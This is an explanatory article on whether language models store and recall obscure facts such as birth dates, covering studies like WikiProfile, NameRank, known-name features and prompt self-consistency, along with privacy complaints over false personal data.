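If fifty newspapers reprinted the obituary word for word and the developer failed to remove the copies, the model would read the same wording fifty times. It might then be able to complete the obituary's sentence but not answer a question about her birthday. It would have a better chance of answering if the date came right after her name than if it came in a later paragraph about "she". Obituaries of famous sculptors might also help by teaching the model to connect names with dates in such texts. In Allen-Zhu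 and Li's experiment, however, the people whose facts became easier to recall because of the celebrities' biographies had biographies that the model read many times.

The three directories probably put their false date close to her name, which makes it easier for the model to learn. But even three exposures are very few by the standards of these experiments, so the model may well learn neither date.

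A model asked for the birth date of someone absent from its training text would probably give one anyway. Zucchet and colleagues tested their model on such people. As soon as it began to learn facts about the people in its training text, it also began to make overconfident, wrong predictions about the others. It was less confident about them than about the people in its training text, but it no longer predicted each answer according to its overall frequency, which would have been the best it could do.

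### Larger models and real facts

The exposure counts don't carry over to commercial models. Gu and colleagues found that the share of biographies needed for learning falls as models grow, following a power law, and they warn that results from a small model may not carry over to a larger one. They saw similar thresholds in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The count also depends on the test. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports that, in models with 360 million parameters, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about invented facts rose quickly up to about 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000.

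The estimate of 2 bits per parameter isn't settled either. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites both this figure and an estimate of about 3.6 bits by Morris and colleagues, who used a different method. Real facts are also related to one another in ways that the random attributes aren't, which should make many of them easier to learn, though not birthdays.

Rare facts are also harder to recall for larger models trained on real facts. He, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, trained existing models on 46 million facts from the database Wikidata. The largest, LLaMA-2 with 13 billion parameters, scored about 82 per cent on a sample of them, and every model recalled facts about frequently mentioned subjects better than facts about rare ones. Moving from 7 to 13 billion parameters made no significant difference to recall of the rare facts. The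 models had already been trained on a lot of web text, so they may have learned some of the popular facts beforehand. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) treats model size and topic frequency as separate influences on recall and combines them in one formula.

Training choices unrelated to the text can also change how many exposures a fact needs. Lu and Zhang's main experiment compared ordinary training with training in NVFP4, an Nvidia format that stores numbers in four bits. On the web mixture, the four-bit model needed about 1.5 times as many exposures to reach the same recall, but its loss on ordinary web text was only 2 per cent higher, so a developer who judged the training by that loss would hardly notice the difference. Lu and Zhang simulated the format on models with fewer than 100 million parameters, and it is not yet known whether the penalty grows or shrinks in commercial models.

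## Facts that are stored but not recalled: the WikiProfile experiment

In the early 2020s, when a language model gave wrong answers about obscure subjects, researchers usually concluded that it had never stored the facts. Their evidence was that models answered more accurately when a fact appeared more often in the training text, or when its subject was more popular.

Kandpal and colleagues linked accuracy to the number of relevant documents, which they defined as those that mention both the subject and the answer. They checked a sample of 300 relevant documents and found that a third contained enough information to answer the question. When the subject and the answer appeared together fewer than five times, the number of documents that mentioned only the subject did not predict accuracy. So a hundred exhibition reviews of Lindqvist's work would be unlikely to help a model recall her birth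 date if none of them gave it.

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated that, if the trend among the BLOOM models continued, a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to answer questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents as well as people who could read the background text. That is over five million times as many parameters as the largest BLOOM model had.

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, which anyone can look up, instead of document counts. Their test, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions of 16 types, such as who directed a film or in which city a person was born, and none of the answers is a date. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, a version of GPT-3 was right 19 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than a model with 6 billion parameters, at about 15 per cent.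 Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects.

Yuan, Pan and colleagues built a test that does include dates (*Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall*, 2024). Its 20,000 questions cover 134 properties, 22 of which are dates, including date of birth. Half the questions are about popular subjects and half about unpopular ones, but every subject has a Wikipedia article that contains the answer. GPT-4, the best of 31 models, correctly answered 65.9 per cent of a hand-checked subset of 2,000 questions. The models did well on properties related to countries but struggled with dates.

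We can't tell from these scores whether a model that answered wrongly had never stored the fact or had failed to recall it. Another experiment by Yuan and colleagues suggests that recall can fail. They put ten example questions with answers before each test question. LLaMA-65B, an open model from Meta, scored 52 per cent when the example answers were correct and 29 per cent when they were false. Its weights were the same both times, so it had probably stored many of the facts it got wrong after the false examples, though it may have been imitating those examples.

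### Testing storage and recall separately

Calderon and colleagues built a test called WikiProfile that measures encoding and recall separately for each fact. It contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. They chose Wikipedia because developers are likely to give it priority in the training text, so even a small model has had a chance to store the facts.

Gemini-2.5-Pro, a Google model, selected the facts and wrote the questions. It was instructed to pick facts that have a single answer, don't change over time and are hard to guess from the preceding text, and to skip anything in an article's first clause. One example in the instructions of what to skip is a tennis player's birth date, given in brackets after the name. WikiProfile therefore excludes the part of a Wikipedia article that normally gives a birth date, though it does include other dates.

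Each fact has ten questions. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

| Type of question | Number | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 2 | Continue the article, which breaks off just before Paterson's name, or answer a question about the bassist at the end of the same text |
| Direct | 2 | Name the bassist, given the band |
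| Reverse | 2 | Name the band, given the bassist |
| Multiple choice | 4 | Answer the direct and reverse questions by picking from four options |

The two direct questions ask for the same thing in different words, as do the two reverse questions.

Calderon and colleagues asked 13 models from Google and OpenAI these questions, with and without thinking, their term for any intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. They collected eight responses to each question in each condition, about 4.5 million in total, and used Gemini-2.5-Pro to grade them. A second grader based on GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2 per cent of a sample.

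The grade of a question q is the share of correct answers among those that are clearly right or wrong:

g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

The definitions of encoding and knowing both use a threshold of 0.5. If all eight responses are gradable, at least five must be correct.

- A model **encodes** a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for any of its two encoding questions.
- A model **knows** a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for all of its four direct and reverse questions.

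"Any" is enough for encoding because a model that reliably supplies a fact in one context must have stored it. Knowledge requires "all" because someone who knows a fact should be able to state it however the question is worded. Calderon and colleagues always measure encoding with the model's thinking turned off, since a model that can think might work out an answer it hasn't stored.

For Lindqvist's birth date, a reverse question would be "Which sculptor was born on 14 November 1951?"

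### Five profiles

Under the two definitions, each fact has one of five profiles for a given model. The table shows how common each profile was in two leading models of 2025, Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5, and in Gemma3-27B, a much smaller open model.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
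| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |

Inference without encoding is the least clear of these. The model may have derived the answer from other facts or made an educated guess, or the encoding questions may have missed a fact that it had stored.

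The two leading models encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent without thinking and 11 to 12 per cent with it. GPT-5 had encoded about three quarters of the facts it failed to recall both with and without thinking.

Larger models store more facts, but they don't necessarily recall more of what they store. In the Gemma3 family, encoding failures fell from 85 per cent in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23 per cent in the 27-billion model, while recall failures rose from 13 per cent to a peak of 33 per cent in the 12-billion model.

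The exact percentages depend on the threshold, but the overall pattern held when Calderon and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.99. The leading models still encoded nearly all the facts, and recall failures made up an even larger share of the errors.

Requiring the model to pass all four questions makes recall look worse than it would to a typical user, who wants to know when Lindqvist was born rather than which sculptor was born on a given day. Without thinking, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9 per cent of the facts it had encoded, both reverse questions for 74 per cent, and all four for only about 65 per cent. The failure rate for the kind of question people ask about birth dates is therefore closer to one in six than one in three.

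The models had much less trouble with reverse questions when they could choose from four options. Reverse questions were then easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have stored the connection in both directions but have trouble producing the answer in the reverse direction. The wording of the questions mattered little, as none of 104 comparisons between the two wordings showed a significant difference.

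### Popular and rare facts

To see whether the long tail is a problem of storage or of recall, Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most viewed fifth of the pages with facts from the least viewed fifth. These are the results for Gemini-3-Pro:

| | Popular facts | Rare facts |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Recalled directly, as a share of encoded facts | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Recalled with or without thinking, as a share of encoded facts | 95.9% | 83.4% |

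The model both encodes and directly recalls 84 per cent of popular facts and 60 per cent of rare ones (the product of the first two rows). If it encoded rare facts as often as popular ones but recalled them no better, the 60 per cent would rise only to 63, so nearly all of the gap comes from recall.

The other leading models showed the same pattern. In the three smallest Gemma3 models, however, the gap in recall was not much larger than the gap in encoding. The conclusion drawn from the 2022 tests may therefore have been correct for BLOOM and GPT-3, which may not have stored many of the rare facts they got wrong, even if later, larger models have stored most of them.

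Calderon and colleagues suggest that recall depends on how closely a question resembles the text in which the model learned the fact. This may fit the controlled exposure experiments, in which models could complete a biography they had read in only one wording but failed most questions about it. Page views are only a rough measure of how often a fact appears in training text, and Calderon and colleagues expect a direct count to show an even larger difference between popular and rare facts.

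### What thinking adds

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with only 5 to 20 per cent of the facts they had not encoded. Thinking improved Gemini-3-Pro's recall by 20.1 percentage points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones.

This is surprising, because the questions don't call for several steps of reasoning. Thinking may make the answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right by luck. Someone who guessed a birthday at random eight times would have about a 2 per cent chance of being right at least once, but practically no chance of being right seven times. More varied guessing should therefore increase the number of questions answered correctly at least once, but not the number answered correctly consistently.

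In the models trained to think, thinking increased both the number of questions with at least one correct answer and the consistency of the correct answers. In the Gemma3 models, which Calderon and colleagues simply told to reason step by step, it increased the first but reduced the second, so thinking seems mainly to have added guesses.

The models may have worked out the answers from other facts, which is harder to rule out. A model that has not stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it, which would explain why thinking helps so little with facts that are not stored. Calderon and colleagues consider this explanation less likely than better recall, because a model that has stored the answer does not need to derive it.

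Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied the effect in three models whose thinking can be switched on and off. They used two sets of 1,000 questions, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions, and took up to 100 answers to each question. They measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. Pass@k was higher with thinking in every model and on both sets, and the gap often widened as k grew. In some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, thinking nearly doubled pass@k.

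Thinking can therefore produce answers that a model would be very unlikely to give without it, even in a hundred tries. A vote among repeated answers can't choose a date that appears in none of them. A higher pass@k could also come from more varied guessing. Gekhman and colleagues ran further experiments on Gemini-2.5-Flash to find out why thinking helped.

The researchers first replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original, and had the model answer again. Accuracy rose from 20.6 per cent without reasoning to 26.2 per cent with the repeated sentence on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less. The model runs a computation for every token, so a longer text gives it more computation before it answers, even if the text is meaningless.

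One question was what year the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington. Without thinking, the model answered 2019. With its own reasoning or with filler of similar length, it gave the correct year, 2018. But filler never helped as much as real reasoning, and on SimpleQA-Verified its benefit shrank when it exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the content of the reasoning also matters. They extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any statement that revealed the answer, and gave the rest back to the model. It did better with these facts than with filler of the same length, and on EntityQuestions it did as well as with its full reasoning. For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model failed without thinking but succeeded once it had the list of the first nine.

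The facts that a model recalls in this way can be false. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was correct 41.4 per cent of the time when every checked statement in the reasoning was true, and 26.4 per cent when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 per cent. This is partly because hard questions produce both more false statements and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question.

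Keeping only reasoning that contained facts, and only correct ones, raised accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9 to 31.3 per cent. But the facts were checked using web search, and someone who can search the web could look for the birth date itself. For a sculptor as little known as Lindqvist, a model may also have few true facts to start from. If it invents an art school and a graduation year, it may then infer a birth year that fits them.

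Thinking could probably help models recall more than it does now. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested four reasoning models with and without an instruction to think step by step. They concluded that, by default, the models do not reason in the way that best helps recall, and that reinforcement learning can improve this. However, *Blind Men and the Elephant* reports that thinking made two small models slightly less likely to recall every documented account of a fact.

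*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes another way, besides thinking, to look for facts that a model has stored but doesn't recall. Researchers supply the first token of the correct answer and let the model produce the rest. For Lindqvist, they could start the reply with "14" and see whether the model continues with "November 1951". Because any hint might change the answer, they compare the results with those from wrong first tokens of the same type that were equally probable beforehand.

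### People without a Wikipedia page

People with Wikipedia pages are less obscure than Marta Lindqvist. The "rare" facts in WikiProfile come from pages with few views, but developers favour Wikipedia as a source and other websites often copy it. Calderon and colleagues describe Wikipedia as a domain of relatively prominent facts and warn that their findings may not apply to other text. The figure of 95 to 98 per cent is therefore weak evidence about people who have no page. Lindqvist's true birth date appears in a single obituary, and the controlled exposure experiments suggest that a model is unlikely to store a fact it reads only once.

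A Wikipedia page wouldn't necessarily solve the problem either. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* includes 557 questions about places and institutions such as museums, universities and bridges, many of them about founding years. Models were much better at naming prominent places and institutions than less prominent ones, but only slightly better at dating them. The proposed explanation is that each fact has to appear often enough itself, however well known its subject is. These dates are founding years rather than birth dates, but Kandpal and colleagues' document counts suggest the same explanation.

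Thinking may help a model recall the birth date of someone like Lindqvist, but only if the model has stored it. Otherwise, the model can't infer the day and month from other facts about her, though it can still reason at length and end with an exact date.

A researcher could test whether the model has encoded the date by giving it the obituary up to the words "was born on" and collecting several continuations with thinking turned off. If most give 14 November 1951, the model has encoded the date. If they give other dates, it probably hasn't, although the test can miss facts. The test requires the obituary, so a researcher can use it to explain why a model gets the date wrong, but it can't help someone who is still looking for the date.

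## Whether a model knows who is meant: tests of name recognition

A question about the sculptor Marta Lindqvist's birth date gives a model little more than her name. To answer from memory, the model has to connect the name with what it has stored about her. It may have stored several facts about her but not the date, or her name may only resemble names it has often read. Several tests measure whether models recognise a name at all.

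### A website that asks 13 models

The website In the Weights appeared in June 2026. PoweredbyAI's *In the Weights is your new AI-centric vanity search* (2026) presents it as a successor to googling oneself. A visitor types in a name, and the site asks 13 models who that person is, without letting them search the web. The models range from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 down to Llama 3.2 1B, which takes up about one gigabyte.

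beSpacific's *Are You In the Weights* reproduces the site's account of its method. Each model may list up to ten people with that name, giving a short description and a level of confidence for each. The software then groups similar descriptions and computes a strength score, which is the average of how strongly each model recognised the person, plus a bonus for the number of models that did. Mozart, Shakespeare and Taylor Swift reach the maximum of 996, according to The Decoder's *Website "In the Weights" shows whether AI models know who you are*, whose own writer scored 262.

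The score depends heavily on the models' stated confidence. *Who's in the weights?*, an unsigned experiment, looked up 291 people on the site and found that average confidence was about 90 out of 100 in one model and 18 in another. The models' rankings of who was more famous agreed more closely. People with more Wikipedia page views tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak.

A high score doesn't show the descriptions are true. The site's makers, former OpenAI employees Joey Flynn and Thomas Dimson, warn that models can invent biographical details.

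### NameRank

Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, check models' replies against facts. Their test, NameRank, covers 4,685 people and things in 54 groups, including researchers, athletes, software and scientific papers. They asked 36 models about each one and told the models to reply "unknown" if they did not recognise the name. The prompt adds a short description, as in "Marta Lindqvist, who is a sculptor", to distinguish people with the same name, but it never mentions works or dates.

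Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, compares each reply with a reference text about the person. It counts the reply as recognition only if it contains at least one specific fact that is true of this person, hard to guess and not implied by the prompt. A reply that Lindqvist is a Scandinavian artist interested in form and material would earn nothing. The score is a simple fraction:

NameRank = number of models that recognise the name / 36

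A score of 0.12 means that about four models recognised the person. Invented people scored 0.02 or less, so the judge rarely counted a fluent but made-up answer as knowledge.

Working researchers averaged 0.40, and winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics, the Turing Award or the Fields Medal scored above 0.95. Gold medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad averaged only 0.12, and people listed as authors on OpenAI's GPT-5 report averaged 0.09. Li and Shi conclude that models recognise people mainly through works with distinctive names, but the work often scores higher than its maker. For example, the software library Tianshou scored 0.78 and its creator, Jiayi Weng, scored 0.22. If this also holds for art, a model might describe one of Lindqvist's sculptures but not recognise her name.

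Citations are a poor guide to which researchers a model recognises. Among 603 researchers, citation counts explained about 22 per cent of the variation in NameRank, and so did the h-index, which combines the number of someone's papers with how often others cite them. The earlier *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that citations explained about 35 per cent, using 345 researchers and a coarser measure of recognition. It attributed the rest to how distinctive a name is, whether a named work is attached to it, and how much people write about the field. Li and Shi also found that models recognised computer scientists at MIT and Berkeley more often than those at San Diego and Irvine with similar citation counts. They think this is because more English text on the web discusses the MIT and Berkeley researchers.

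Li and Shi also tested whether models can report whom they recognise. They asked models which of two names they recognised better, and built rankings from many such pairs. The combined ranking matched measured recognition well, with a correlation of about 0.83. But an individual model's ranking followed how widely the whole panel recognised a name (a correlation of about 0.6), and had almost no relation to that model's own record on names it demonstrably knew. This is a reason to be careful with In the Weights, which also relies on self-reports, although it asks for a confidence level rather than a comparison. In Li and Shi's test, models did at least almost never choose an invented name over one they really knew.

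A high NameRank doesn't show that a model has stored a person's birth date, because any specific fact about the person counts toward it. Li and Shi chose an open question because a model can know one fact about a person but not another.

### Features that mark a name as known

Some models have internal signals that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for these signals in Google's Gemma 2 models, using the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they left out the rest.

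Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break down the numbers a model computes at each token into a few recurring patterns, or features. For each feature they computed

separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

The best features worked for all four kinds of name. In the question "When was the player LeBron James born?", the name activated a known-name feature. The same question about Wilson Brown, a made-up player, activated an unknown-name feature, as did the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

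To test whether these features affect what a model answers, Ferrando and colleagues changed them while the model was running:

new state = old state + α × d

Here d is the pattern for one feature and α sets how strongly to add it. They asked the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model 100 questions about unknown names. With the unknown-name feature strengthened, it declined nearly all of them. When they altered the weights so that the model could no longer produce this feature, it declined far less often than usual. Without any change, the model declined to answer about Wilson Brown, but it invented an answer when they strengthened the known-name feature. They could also make it decline a question about a famous player.

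The added pattern was about twice as large as the model's normal internal state, and strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly on average. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. Still, the experiments are good evidence that the features help determine whether the model answers.

These features also affect recall. In these models, early parts of the network gather the information in a name into its last token, and later parts fetch facts from there. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the later parts draw less on the name, even when the person was famous. Ferrando and colleagues had found the features in the model before its chat training, so chat training probably reused an existing signal to teach the model when to decline to answer.

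*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a related mechanism in which the model declines to answer by default and answers only when features that respond to known names suppress that default.

### A familiar name without the date

Both mechanisms respond to the name rather than to the particular fact the user wants. Suppose exhibition reviews have made "Marta Lindqvist" familiar to a model, but none gives her birth date. Her name could activate the known-name feature and suppress the refusal, and the model would then produce the most probable date. If her name had been unfamiliar, the model might have declined to answer, so a little publicity could make a false date more likely.

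This is an inference from the experiments, because Ferrando and colleagues excluded half-known names. But their definition of a known name shows how the problem can arise. A name counts as known if the model gets the player's team and birthplace right, even if it has never stored the player's birth date.

Models may also contain a signal that an answer is wrong, yet give the answer anyway. Among questions that a small Gemma chat model had answered instead of declining, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that tended to differ between right and wrong answers. Using it to compare one right and one wrong answer would identify the wrong one about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* similarly reports that Llama 3.1 8B represents whether a question has an answer, but that this is separate from its tendency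 to abstain.

Asking the model directly may not help much. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a person or thing, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names.

### People with the same name

A model can also recognise a name and connect it with the wrong person. In *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*, Magnussen and Böhme list this as a cause of false personal data and note that models can merge facts about different people into one description.

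Imagine that there were also a well-known swimmer called Marta Lindqvist, born on 9 August 1988. Both women's names consist of the same tokens, so only the surrounding words can tell the model which one a user means. Without the word "sculptor" in the question, the swimmer's date would probably come first. Even with it, the model might attach the swimmer's birthday to the sculptor's career. The date would be real and easy to find online, which could make the mistake harder to notice. (Web searches can mix up namesakes too.)

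It is unclear how much a shared name reduces a model's ability to identify a person. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that common East Asian surnames roughly halved recognition of researchers. The 291-person experiment compared German footballers who had unique names with equally famous ones who shared theirs with other notable people, and found only a small disadvantage for those with shared names. Neither comparison counted how often a model attributes one person's birth date to another.

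A model can confuse people who don't share a name if they appear in the same texts. In August 2024, Microsoft's Bing Copilot described the German journalist Martin Bernklau as a child abuser and a fraudster. Magnussen and Böhme explain that these were crimes Bernklau had reported on. Copilot could search the web, so the confusion may have arisen when it processed articles it had found, rather than in its parametric memory.

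### What models say about ordinary people

In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) present LMP2, a tool that shows people what a model associates with their name. They first tested its method on eight models, using 100 famous people, 100 invented names and 50 attributes such as eye colour and date of birth.

The method has a model complete a sentence that breaks off early in its last word, such as "Jane Doe's eye colour is bl". It tests each attribute with up to five wordings, and tries each wording with the beginning of the true answer and with 20 random beginnings. It then compares the results with those for the same sentences with "This person" in place of the name, to measure how much the name contributes.

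For famous people, at least 83 per cent of the birth dates GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave counted as correct. Staufer and Morehouse calculate that a random guess at a full date would be right less than once in 35,000 tries, so the models must have recalled many of these dates. The exact percentage is less certain, because the scoring also accepted answers that a program rated as similar enough to the true date, and a wrong date can look very similar to the right one.

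Next, 303 residents of the European Union looked up their own names. Each picked three attributes, and only GPT-4o answered. These are some of the results, as the participants judged them:

| Attribute | GPT-4o was correct | Participant said it was online |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| Native language | 76.8% | 66.1% |
| Eye colour | 72.2% | 33.3% |
| Place of birth | 38.5% | 33.3% |
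| Occupation | 6.7% | 83.3% |
| Date of birth | 4.4% | 48.9% |

GPT-4o did badly on occupations, which were usually online, and well on eye colour, the opposite of what we would expect if it had recalled most of the correct answers. Some answers can be guessed from a name, since a first name often reveals a person's sex and a Portuguese surname suggests that the person speaks Portuguese. Accuracy was 50.3 per cent for participants who thought their names revealed their background and 28.4 per cent for those who thought they didn't.

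Staufer and Morehouse argue that inference from names can't explain all of GPT-4o's correct answers. GPT-4o was right about 60.8 per cent of the attributes that participants had seen or put online, and 32.2 per cent of the others. But sex, the attribute people picked most often, is easy to guess and usually online, which may account for part of that gap. The researchers also point out that GPT-4o often got less common eye colours right, such as blue, which it would have missed by always guessing brown. The method may have helped here, because the first two letters of the true colour were always among the prompts, and the comparison with "This person" may not completely remove that advantage.

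A name gives no clue to the day someone was born, so birth dates are a cleaner test of recall. Only two of the date-of-birth results were correct, even though the prompts included the first two digits of the true date and about half of the participants who checked said their birth date was online. The tool often cut dates short, so even those two may have been incomplete. Lindqvist has an obituary and newspaper coverage, but for this purpose she is probably closer to the participants than to the famous people.

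### A complaint about a wrong birth date

In April 2024, the Austrian privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI because ChatGPT had repeatedly given a public figure the wrong date of birth. The complaint did not name the person, but noyb's founder, the lawyer Max Schrems, confirmed to Fortune that he was the public figure (*Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations*, 2024). The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and lets people have false data corrected.

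Schrems had asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving the wrong date but, according to the complaint, learned that this was impossible. heise online's *ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI said it could block answers to certain requests, such as those containing his name, but only by blocking all information about him. The complaint adds that OpenAI did not disclose where the date came from. AI News' *OpenAI faces complaint over fictional outputs* quotes the company's argument that factual accuracy in language models "remains an area of active research".

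OpenAI's reply makes sense, since the weights hold no list of facts for an engineer to correct, and the wrong date may not have come from any document. Microsoft blocked Bernklau's name, but Magnussen and Böhme warn that blocking a journalist's name may keep readers and employers who rely on chatbots from finding the journalist's work.

noyb asked the Austrian data protection authority to investigate, order OpenAI to comply and impose a fine. The 2024 reports cover the filing of the complaint, not a ruling. The wider legal question was still open in February 2026, when Staufer and Morehouse described how far such rights should extend to generative AI as a matter of active debate.

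They propose that a model's statement about someone, true or false, should count as personal data only if the model makes it consistently. The person would then have a limited right to have it corrected or erased. Under that rule, Lindqvist could have objected if a model always said she was born on 1 January 1952, but not if it gave a different wrong date each time.

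## One birth date asked for in 32 wordings

A user who doesn't know someone's birth date can't tell whether a chatbot's answer is right, but can ask again and see whether the answer changes. Jacomy and Borra (2024), in *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, tested how much this reveals. They asked language models for the birth dates of 128 people, using 32 wordings for each person, and compared the answers with one another and with Wikipedia.

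They chose the people from four Wikipedia lists: French people, Japanese people, Ethiopians, and people from Portland, Oregon. From each list they took 16 men and 16 women of varying fame, measured by views of each person's English Wikipedia page from January 2017 to January 2023. So everyone in the test had a page, unlike Marta Lindqvist.

For Lindqvist, the basic prompt would be "Using the YYYY-MM-DD format, the precise date Marta Lindqvist was born is", for the model to complete. Jacomy and Borra made five small changes in every possible combination, which gives 2⁵ = 32 versions. The changes were to replace "precise" with "exact", "date" with "day" and "was born" with "birth date", to move the format instruction, and to drop the initial capital.

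They tested seven models in nine set-ups, because they tested one Llama model with two forms of the prompt and one GPT-3 model on two dates. They made a total of 36,864 requests. They set the temperature to 0, or to 0.01 where 0 was unavailable, so differences between answers came almost entirely from the wording.

At temperature 0, a model gives the most probable date, even if that date is only slightly more probable than the next. A model with almost no information about a birth date can therefore still give the same answer to all 32 prompts.

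### Measuring agreement

Jacomy and Borra measured self-consistency with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the probability that two answers picked at random (possibly the same one twice) give the same date:

H = Σ (n_d / n)²

Here n_d is the number of answers that give date d, and n is the total number of dates. Suppose that 16 of 32 answers say Lindqvist was born on 1 January 1952, eight say 14 November 1951, and the other eight all give different dates. Then

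H = (16/32)² + (8/32)² + 8 × (1/32)² = 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0078 = 0.32, or 32 per cent.

| 32 answers | Index |
|---|---|
| All the same | 100% |
| 29 the same, three others all different | 82% |
| 16 the same, eight the same, eight others all different | 32% |
| All different | 3% |

The index ignores replies that contain no usable date, so a model that gave a usable date in only one of its 32 replies would score 100 per cent. This probably explains why FLAN-T5, a small Google model, had a perfect score for four people, even though 98.8 per cent of its replies contained no usable date and it was never right.

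### Fame, agreement and accuracy

The models' answers were more consistent for famous people. Averaged over all nine set-ups, self-consistency had a correlation of 0.72 with the logarithm of page views. GPT-4 had the highest average index, at 70.5 per cent. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically reached 80 per cent for people with about 100,000 page views, while the older GPT-3 did so only at about a million.

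GPT-4 gave the right birth date 54.4 per cent of the time overall, and 90.8 per cent of the time when all 32 answers agreed. The second figure is higher because the answers agreed for people whose dates GPT-4 recalled reliably, who were probably more famous than average. Asking 32 times did not make GPT-4 more accurate.

With FALCON-7B, a small open model, agreement between answers was almost no indication that they were right. All its answers agreed for 20 people, and it was right about one of them. It gave a usable date in about 99 per cent of its replies, so missing dates don't explain this. Its answers agreed slightly less for more famous people. It gave the same wrong date every time for Roman Tesfaye, whose page had 9,800 views, but many different dates for the singer Elliott Smith, whose page had 5.5 million. Jacomy and Borra suspect that the model generally can't recall birth dates,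 and that unknown factors determine whether it repeats itself.

They also argue that GPT-4 knows when Steve Jobs was born, because it gave the true date in all 32 replies and is unlikely to have done so by luck. This definition of knowledge requires the date to be true, so it doesn't help a user who is still trying to find the date.

These are models of 2023, and the figures are history. Later models recall many more facts, and many chatbots can now search the web.

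### Remembering the year but losing the day

The models sometimes gave different birth years for the same person, as well as different days. Jacomy and Borra calculated the standard deviation of the dates each model gave for a person. If a model always got the year right and picked the day at random, the standard deviation would be about 105 days. The averages were 296 days for GPT-4, 544 for GPT-3.5 and about 17,000 days, or 46 years, for one of the Llama set-ups.

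So even the best models often got the year wrong too. The averages include people whose dates never varied, so the spread for the others was wider than these averages.

Jon Micah Sumrall, the singer of the band Kutless, was born on 13 October 1980 according to Wikipedia. In April 2024, Jacomy and Borra asked ChatGPT for his birth date in five separate chats and got five wrong dates between October 1977 and May 1980, with a standard deviation of about a year. The replies got his age roughly right, but each gave an exact day. When they asked whether it knew the date with certainty, the answer was sometimes yes and sometimes no, but most often ChatGPT suggested that it didn't know and gave a date anyway.

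Answers with a small spread can still give the wrong year. Lindqvist's true birth date and the false one in the directories are only 48 days apart, but they fall in different years. If a model switched between them, the standard deviation of its answers would be at most 24 days, but some of those answers would have the wrong year.

### Repeating a question or rewording it

Rewording a question is a harder test of a model than repeating it. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares the two at the same temperature. In 11 of 12 settings, answers differed in correctness more often when the question was reworded than when it was repeated. For Qwen-3 8B, an open Chinese model, on a test of common misconceptions, the rates were 17.2 per cent with rewording and 6.6 per cent with repetition.

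This seems to conflict with WikiProfile, where Calderon and colleagues found that the wording of a question mattered little. But they compared overall success rates, which can be equal even if many individual answers change. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded factual and mathematical questions. Overall accuracy usually changed only modestly, but sometimes 23 per cent or more of the individual answers switched between right and wrong. At least one wording often produced the right answer, so a model that gives a wrong date may still have stored the true one.

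### Why agreement can match accuracy

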